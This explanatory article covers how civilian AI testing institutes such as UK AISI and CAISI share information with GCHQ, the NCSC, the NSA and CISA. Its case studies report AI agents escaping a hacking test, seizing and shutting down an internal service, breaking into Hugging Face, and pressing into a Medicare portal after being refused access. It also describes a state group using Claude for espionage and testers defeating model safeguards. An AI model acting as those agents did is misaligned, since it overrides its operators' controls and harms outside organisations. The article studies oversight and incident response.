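# Intelligence sharing between civilian AI institutes and national security agencies

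## What are AI institutes and intelligence agencies, and what does fusion between them mean?

Several governments have set up small public bodies that test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advise ministers on the risks. These governments also have much older intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse secret information about foreign states and other threats, and cyber agencies, which protect computer networks and warn of attacks. A testing body may find that a new model can break into a well-defended network, while an intelligence agency may know which foreign group is trying to break into such networks and what tools it uses. A government needs both facts to judge the danger.

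Intelligence sharing is any passing of information between AI institutes and intelligence agencies. Fusion goes further by combining information from separate bodies into one assessment, through shared staff, shared systems or joint work. In this field, "intelligence" can mean secret information and its analysis, as in "intelligence agency", or what a machine can do, as in "artificial intelligence".

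### What an AI institute does

An AI institute is a government body, usually in a civilian ministry, that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works mostly on measurement and technical standards. Both institutes are fairly small. UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

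The models come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They hand models over by agreement, often before release. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reported new agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover joint research and tests before and after release.

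Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards, meaning it lacks some of the training or filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that it refused that wording on that day, but learns little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. When the model doesn't refuse, the tester can have it attack a practice network or answer questions about handling a pathogen, and score the result. Testers also attack the safeguards separately to see how hard they are to defeat.

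Some of this work requires secret knowledge. To check whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would succeed, testers need to know the correct method, which governments do not publish. For this reason, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, and said that the new institute would draw on specialists from the defence and security services. The British institute was therefore meant to have links with those services from the start, to help it test models.

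### How it differs from a regulator, an intelligence agency and a cyber agency

An AI institute tests models but, unlike a regulator, cannot make companies act on the results. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its AI institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also conceded that tests may fail to find the limits of what a model can do. CAISI works under similar limits, making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards. Such institutes therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. A developer that stops trusting an institute can send it fewer models or share less information about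 them.

Intelligence agencies work mostly in secret, and most of the people they monitor have not consented. Britain's GCHQ intercepts communications, and MI5 works against spies and terrorists inside the country. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, while the National Security Agency (NSA) does much the same work as GCHQ. The NSA (2026) describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and cybersecurity. These two jobs can conflict, because a flaw in widely used software can be repaired to protect networks at home or left open to exploit in an adversary's network. An AI model that is good at finding flaws is useful for both jobs.

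Cyber agencies protect computer systems, and their place in government varies by country. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, so a British tester who consults it is dealing with part of an intelligence agency. Its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Unlike an AI institute, CISA can issue some binding orders. Its network security directives bind civilian federal agencies but not the companies that build AI models.

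### Names and renamings

The British body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on its current official NIST page.

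That last change followed an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, federal agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it covers the same technologies. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that older regulations and contracts keep their wording, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

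An "SI evaluation" in an American document from late 2026 is the same thing as an "AI evaluation" from that summer. The new term can mislead. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) immediately noted that researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms humans at every mental task. The official definition does not require this.

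The NSA has its own unit for the security of AI systems, the AI Security Center. The NSA (2026) still listed it under that name on its website at the start of October 2026, but was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center by 20 October. The older names, CAISI and AI Security Center, are easier to follow across documents from several years.

### What passes in each direction

An institute's most obvious contribution is its test results, which show what each model can do, with how much help, and how well its safeguards hold. It also supplies technical judgement. If a foreign laboratory claims to have trained a powerful model, institute staff who test such models every week are well placed to tell intelligence officers whether the claim is plausible.

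Institutes can also pass on what developers report to them. In 2023 the UK government complained that developers had no clear channel for telling the state what they knew, while competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. It suggested that its institute could act as a trusted go-between. Developers might use such a channel to report incidents, for example. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent, a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, breaks out of the limits set for it during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov.

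Developers can also go to the security agencies, with the institute playing little or no part. In December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to protect communications. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. CAISI did not sign the statement, so the public received AI developers' finding about what AI can do as an assessment by cyber and intelligence officials.

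Intelligence agencies, in turn, can give institutes facts about foreign states, criminals and attacks. Some of these are public. For example, the NSA (2026), with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and others, issued an advisory on attackers linked to the Chinese government who mix automated and hands-on methods to steal sensitive data. An institute could use such material to make its tests resemble real attacks. Much of the rest is secret, often to protect how the agency learned it, since a target who discovers an intercepted line or an informant can cut off that source.

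Sharing more information also increases the risk of circular reporting, in which analysts receive one original report by several routes and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. For example, if a developer tells CAISI, CISA and the NSA about the same misuse of its model and each writes a note, an analyst who receives all three notes may count the developer's report as three separate sources.

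### How secrecy works

Governments sort secret information by the harm that its disclosure would do. The United States has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The UK uses Official, which covers most everyday government business, then Secret and Top Secret. To read material at a given level, a person needs a security clearance, which is permission granted after vetting. The vetting can take months and covers areas such as finances, foreign contacts and past conduct.

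Under the need-to-know rule, people with a security clearance may see only the secrets their jobs require. Under originator control, a body that receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the body that supplied it. A common way to share information despite these limits is a tearline, a less secret version of a report for people without full clearance. The name comes from paper reports, on which a line separated the secret text from a passage that the recipient could tear off and hand on.

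In a hypothetical case, GCHQ intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking group discusses using a commercial AI model to rewrite its malicious software. The report is Top Secret because anyone who read it could work out which messages GCHQ had intercepted. At UK AISI, a tester cleared only to Secret cannot read it, and neither can a colleague with Top Secret clearance who works on biological risks and so has no need to know. The head of cyber testing has both the clearance and the need to know. She reads the report and sees that the model's developer could probably find the group's accounts in a day, but originator control forbids her to call the developer. She asks GCHQ for a tearline, and some time later the developer receives two sentences saying that hostile users are adapting malicious software with its model and that accounts showing a certain pattern are worth checking.

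The developer can now act on the warning, but must take it on trust because the evidence remains classified. How long the warning takes to arrive depends largely on how closely the institute and the agency work together.

### Four degrees of fusion

In the loosest form of fusion, each body keeps its own staff, computer systems and chief, and the bodies exchange reports or meet when someone sees a reason to. CAISI worked this way with the NSA's AI Security Center and CISA on the October 2026 incident practices, which the three bodies, each in a different department, wrote together. The weakness is that the sender has to guess what the other side would want to know.

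Exchanging staff creates a closer link. A liaison officer represents one body inside another, while a seconded officer works for the host temporarily. Either can learn what the host needs and knows whom to ask. Confirmed cases between an AI institute and an intelligence agency are hard to identify, partly because agencies seldom publish where their officers are posted. The AI Security Institute comes close, since its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, and some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community. But these are former employees, who no longer answer to their old agencies.

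A standing joint group is a permanent body for exchanging information, with members, a chair and a programme of work. The American example is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which began in November 2024 and is chaired by CAISI, a civilian body. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members contribute their own expertise and equipment, build tests together and carry out joint risk assessments.

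In the closest form of fusion, a security agency is in charge and the civilian body advises or assists. The NSA took charge of one question in June 2026, under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a classified benchmark, a test whose tasks, threshold or results are secret. The NSA Director determines which AI models have crossed the benchmark's threshold of cyber capability, and these are called "covered frontier models". Developers still take part by choice, since the order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

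Critics of close arrangements worry about mission creep, the gradual use of a body, its powers or its data for purposes beyond those it was set up for. An obvious worry with the NSA, given its two jobs, is that a model that a developer lends for a safety test might also help the agency's spies.

A government can work at several of these degrees of fusion at once, depending on the subject. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, while the NSA Director decides which models count as covered. CAISI may therefore run an unclassified test of a model's hacking skills in the same month the NSA measures those skills in secret.

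## What does each side miss when the two are kept apart?

An attack needs someone with both the intent and the means to carry it out, and an AI model can now be part of the means. The case for sharing is that AI institutes know about the model, while intelligence agencies know about the attacker's aims, money, people and equipment.

Institutes get their knowledge from tests. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. From May that year, UK AISI also tried to defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools unavailable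 to the public. Testers learn from this work how much a determined user could do with a model, but not whether any such user exists.

An intelligence agency might learn from intercepted messages that a criminal group wants to attack a water company but has little technical skill. A few years ago, analysts could reasonably have treated that group as a low priority. If a model can now do the technical work, that judgement is out of date, and the analysts may not notice unless they follow the results of model tests. An institute can make the opposite mistake by spending months studying a dangerous ability that no hostile group is trying to use.

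The best-known failure to combine information came before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the CIA and the FBI each held facts about the plotters that the other lacked. National security agencies may have secret information about foreign AI developers, most of which do not send their models to British or American institutes.

### A worked example

Suppose a government receives a tip that a group plans to use a particular AI model to attack a water company. Officials know from experience that only 1% of such tips describe a serious plot. Out of 10,000 tips, 100 would describe real plots and 9,900 would be false alarms.

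The institute tests the model and finds that it can do what the tip describes. Real plotters usually choose a tool that works, while people who invent plots often describe things the model cannot do. Suppose the institute gets this result for 50 of the 100 real plots and 990 of the 9,900 false alarms. The result is then five times as likely if the plot is real (50% against 10%). Of the 1,040 tips with this result, 50 are real, so the institute alone would estimate the probability of a real plot at about 4.8%.

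The agency, meanwhile, finds that the group has been buying the kind of equipment used at water plants. Suppose it finds such purchases in 40 of the real plots and 495 of the false alarms, which makes a purchase eight times as likely when the plot is real. On its own, the agency would put the probability that the plot is real at 40 in 535, or about 7.5%.

If the two findings are independent, half of the 40 real plots that the agency picks out will also have the institute's result, as will a tenth of the 495 false alarms. That leaves 20 real plots and about 50 false alarms, so the probability that a case with both findings is a real plot rises to about 29%. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5 and then by 8 gives the same answer, since odds of 40 to 99 are a probability of 40 in 139.

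At 29%, the tip is still more likely false than true, but officials might well want to warn the water company. If their threshold for a warning were 20%, they would issue one only after the institute and the agency had compared findings. Sharing can also prevent a false alarm. If the institute had found that the model could not do what the tip described, the agency's estimate would have fallen from 7.5% to about 4.3%.

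These numbers are invented, and the jump to 29% depends on the findings being independent. In practice they may not be, because a group serious enough to buy equipment, even for some unrelated crime, may also be likely to pick a capable model. If the agency's finding only doubled the odds once officials knew the institute's result, the combined probability would be about 9%.

### When two reports have one source

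In circular reporting, the two bodies' evidence overlaps completely. Suppose neither body has tested or intercepted anything, but the model's developer noticed a suspicious account and sent both the same report. In its note, the institute treats the report as five times as likely if the plot is real as if it is not. The agency treats it as eight times as likely and leaves the developer's name out of its note.

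The two notes rest on one piece of evidence, which the institute and the agency have weighed differently. The right answer is 4.8% if the institute weighed it correctly and 7.5% if the agency did. An analyst who treats the notes as separate evidence will arrive at 29%, which is about four to six times too high. More copies make the error worse. With three notes that each repeat the report at a weight of five, the analyst would arrive at 56%.

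Analysts can avoid this by asking where each report came from, but secrecy makes it harder to ask. An agency that writes a tearline usually removes the details that would identify its source. The institute would need those details to recognise a developer's report it had already seen.

The guidance on AI incidents that CAISI, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 could make such double reports common. According to the National Law Review, the three bodies ask developers to share information voluntarily with both CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (formerly the AI Security Center) after making any legally required reports. Each recipient knows that the developer may have written to the other, so they can at least check with each other.

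### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected suspicious activity by users of its Claude models. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human help, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

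Anthropic's staff already had both kinds of knowledge. Their evaluations had found that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling in six months, and they had been tracking how real attackers used AI. Once they spotted the group on their own service, an institute's test results could have added little.

Sharing might have helped before mid-September. An agency that was already watching the group, and that knew from an institute how much of a break-in current models could automate, would have had a reason to warn AI developers to look for it. Anything the agencies knew about the group then is secret, so the size of this benefit is unknown. Anthropic was responsible for the two months between detection and publication, although investigations take time and an early announcement can alert the attackers.

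The Paul, Weiss briefing is based on Anthropic's report, as is much of what others have written about GTG-1002. An official who read about the campaign in a legal briefing, a newspaper and a colleague's memo could easily believe that three organisations had independently confirmed it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. The government later gave parliament emails and text messages that show how long each body knew before it told the next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) in the table is the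 country's equivalent of GCHQ and the NSA.

| Period in 2026 (Australian time) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI and Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | OpenAI, Services Australia and the ASD |

Australia's AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the industry department, learned of the incident on 19 September, as did the prime minister's office. Immediate information sharing between the institute and the ASD would therefore have saved at most four of the 92 days. Services Australia had already taken the website offline on 15 September.

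OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests begun after the Hugging Face attack in July. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reports of security flaws, and Services Australia staff first saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", and OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

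The messages show that, by leaving the institute out, officials missed questions about the AI agent's behaviour. Services Australia's security chief told a minister's adviser that his staff had concentrated on checking and fixing the problem "from a cyber incident perspective". They rated the impact as low, which was fair as a measure of damage to the website. Someone who tests AI agents would also have wanted to know why an agent doing routine research kept going when the website refused it access, and whether it had done the same elsewhere. The institute could have helped the ASD put those questions to OpenAI when the ASD contacted the company on 16 September. The adviser's reason for telling the institute was that "we will get asked when they were advised".

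### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking skills broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July. The company had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

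OpenAI had some of the missing information. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, after a new alert, the two companies compared findings and saw that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*.

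For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, while OpenAI knew that its agents had broken out of their limits but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. Sharing is meant to fix this kind of gap, though in this case companies held both pieces of information. A government body that had received reports from both could perhaps have connected the two incidents on 16 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, but the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

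Someone outside OpenAI would have had to hear about the alerts of 27 June or 5 July to prevent the attack. No federal rule required the company to report them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, points out that the federal government does not require reports on models that developers use only internally, and judges that even the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. The voluntary tests that the White House announced in June would not have covered the model behind most of the attack, because they were for models that a company planned to release and this one was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

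The October guidance would cover the events of 5 July. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and it also calls for reports of near misses. If OpenAI had sent CAISI such a report on 5 July, CAISI's testers might have recognised the danger of agents passing messages to one another, which OpenAI says its own incident managers did not. CAISI could have urged the company to keep the tests shut, but could not have ordered it to. The NSA's knowledge of hostile groups would have helped little, because no hostile group took part.

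OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". How much its managers understood at the time is in dispute. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, says the company knew of the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. The research organisation METR, which examined the agents' activity, did not establish when OpenAI became aware of it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

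### Do companies already hold most of what matters?

The three cases support an argument against building close links between institutes and intelligence agencies. As far as the public record shows, companies detected the activity in all three and held the most useful evidence in their own logs. Little of that evidence was classified. Developers also publish a good deal. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 of the company's codes for groups it tracks, and anyone can read the report without a security clearance.

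On this view, a government that wants earlier warning should get developers to report sooner and to talk to one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body. Neither requires an institute to have a link with an intelligence agency. In the Medicare case, a rule that made OpenAI report within three days of recording the incident would have saved 26 days, while the link would have saved four.

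The argument is strong for incidents inside AI companies, but the public cases probably make it look stronger than it is. Companies can publish what they find, whereas an agency that learned of a plot from an intercepted message would usually keep quiet to protect its source. If agencies and institutes had stopped an AI-aided attack together, the public might never hear of it. Such successes may not exist, but three cases that companies chose or were pressed to disclose cannot show how often agencies know something useful.

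A developer's logs also cover only its own service. Attackers can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it on their own computers without the developer seeing. Such models are already useful in security work. Hugging Face used one from China to help end the July attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. If a hostile group used one for an attack, no AI company would have a record of its requests, and an intelligence agency that was watching the group might be the only body able to give a warning. The agency would still need someone who had tested that model to judge how serious the threat was.

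## How is the UK AI Security Institute connected to GCHQ and the NCSC?

The publicly visible link between UK AISI and GCHQ runs mostly through the NCSC, the part of GCHQ that turns the institute's test results into public advice. Other links are older and less visible. Security officials have advised the institute since 2023, a senior GCHQ official ran it for most of a year, and UK AISI and GCHQ both take part in a research laboratory on AI security. Ministers set up these links by announcement, without an Act of Parliament.

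### Security officials on the advisory board

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which recruited an advisory board in 2023. The board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as board members in a review of its first year.

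The board probably did not discuss secret reports. Its members also included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at a Canadian university, and the full board could discuss only what every member was cleared to hear. Such a board is more useful for setting direction. Keast-Butler could tell the institute in general terms which dangers worried GCHQ, and hear from the institute's researchers what new models could do. Officials with the right clearance could then follow up in private.

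### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics saw the change as a retreat from work on other harms, such as bias.

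Before it was renamed, the institute had promised in 2023 to test for dangers to national security, and the head of GCHQ was advising it. The larger change was a new criminal misuse team, which the UK government said would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and MI5. Ministers described the team's job as research. Police know how fraudsters and abusers operate, and the institute can test how much a given model would help such criminals.

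On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, a frontier developer, on using AI to help the economy grow. It was seeking the company's cooperation while moving the institute that tests the company's models closer to the police and the security agencies.

Kyle's department also told Parliament, in a written statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community", and would build on the NCSC's expertise.

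### Dstl and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

Dstl is the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Its staff at Porton Down work on defence against chemical and biological weapons, and could supply the unpublished knowledge that the institute needs for its chemical and biological tests. That is the obvious use of the partnership, though ministers spoke of the two bodies working together without giving examples.

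Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. The government put in an initial £8.22 million, about an eighth of what UK AISI now gets in a year, and hoped that companies would add to it. GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and UK AISI joined, along with the Alan Turing Institute (the national centre for AI research), the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs technology programmes for government.

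The laboratory studies how hostile states might use AI in attacks and how to protect AI systems from attackers. This overlaps with the institute's work, but the institute concentrates on what a particular new model can do. A shared laboratory gives GCHQ's specialists and the institute's researchers a reason to meet to discuss technical problems. University researchers usually want to publish, so they are more likely to study general weaknesses in AI systems than a particular foreign group that GCHQ is watching.

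### A director from GCHQ

Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, replacing Oliver Ilott. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed this only in October, after a journalist asked. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety.

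Beaumont had led an AI research laboratory and handled crises during major terrorist incidents, according to the UK government's *Interim Director* page. Someone with that background knows whom to call at GCHQ and what people there would find useful. He could not freely share what he had read at GCHQ with his new staff, because former officials must still keep the agency's secrets and originator control continues to apply.

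Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His return makes his time at the institute look more like a loan than a change of employer, whatever the formal terms were. GCHQ now has a senior official who knows how the institute works and what it can and cannot test. The institute's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The wording of those agreements would determine whether a departing director could discuss a developer's unreleased model with colleagues at GCHQ.

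The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, has spent the past decade in government departments. UKTN mentions no intelligence career for either. The institute therefore lost its most visible personal link to GCHQ as it was starting to work more closely with the NCSC.

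### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking skills. UK AISI had tested the model before release and published its findings the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The institute tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The other test used a cyber range, a practice network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. On a range called The Last Ones, the model had to complete 32 steps to take control of a simulated company's network. Mythos Preview succeeded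 in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. Nobody was defending or monitoring the network, so the institute left open whether the model could do the same to a company that was watching for intruders.

In April, ministers sent business leaders an open letter that cited the institute's work. They recommended steps that businesses should already take against ordinary attacks, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. They advised boards to take cyber security seriously, and companies to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and sign up to the NCSC's free Early Warning service. In a blog post published alongside the letter, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had neglected their security, The Record reported, but added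 that its skill at finding flaws "can ultimately be a good thing" for defenders.

Ministers wrote to businesses that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. UK AISI, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Ministers may have rounded the later figure down or had a newer one. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. A small business would take the same precautions in either case, but the difference matters to anyone using the figure to plan several years ahead.

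In May the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both earlier trends, though the institute said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap as large as 3 against 6 on The Last Ones would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at it. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

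In the same post, the institute said it helps governments prepare by tracking how fast cyber capabilities are improving, and then works with bodies such as the NCSC, which publish advice to businesses. Shortly before the Mythos evaluation, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* publicised a joint blog post with the NCSC on ways for defenders to use AI, including making systems harder to attack.

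None of the NCSC's April advice needed secret information, and companies could have received most of it years earlier. The institute's results gave companies a reason to act on it sooner. Publication also spread the findings well beyond the NCSC. At the end of April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the British assessment of Mythos in its own advice and called it the first independent assessment.

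### Zero Energy

By December 2026, the NCSC was involved before testing began. After April, the institute built a series of harder cyber ranges in consultation with the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC helped review the security design of the hardest range, Zero Energy, and the American company SpecterOps helped build the range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

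Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. The model starts on an attacker's computer that is connected to the network but has no login for the company's Windows systems. It has to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

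The institute published many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated software guarded the machines, but no security team responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is true of few real companies. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without breaking into the outer ones first. The NCSC's review of the design had either missed this fault or not covered it.

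The NCSC published its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the results, so its staff must have seen the findings before the public did. In it, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also made a judgement that the institute could not have made by itself. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help.

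That judgement needed both the institute's knowledge of what the models could do to a network it had fully configured itself and the NCSC's knowledge of how real networks compare, which comes from advising organisations and helping them after attacks. Haigh also predicted that similar abilities would be freely available during 2027, based on the institute's estimate that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. He told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to fix known flaws within hours.

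This is the clearest public example of the two bodies combining what they know, in this case test results and a cyber agency's experience of defending networks. Haigh's argument did not rely on intercepted messages or other secrets about an attacker.

### Beyond the published results

The published evaluations give scores, methods and warnings about how to interpret the results. Outsiders cannot tell from them whether GCHQ received more detailed results, whether its knowledge of hostile groups influenced which attacks were simulated, or whether the NCSC passes the institute's findings to the part of GCHQ that collects foreign intelligence. All three would be normal in a close partnership and would normally be secret.

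Ministers also hear from the two bodies separately. At the end of November 2026, the institute's leaders warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". Burnham asked them to publish the text, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The NCSC has said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The agency also publishes a forecast of the threat up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026).

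In October the government asked the institute, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to work out together how to respond when an AI agent gets out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the plans settle who should notify whom, British officials could avoid what happened in Australia, where the AI institute heard about the Medicare incident after the cyber specialists had begun to deal with it.

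### The institute's place in government

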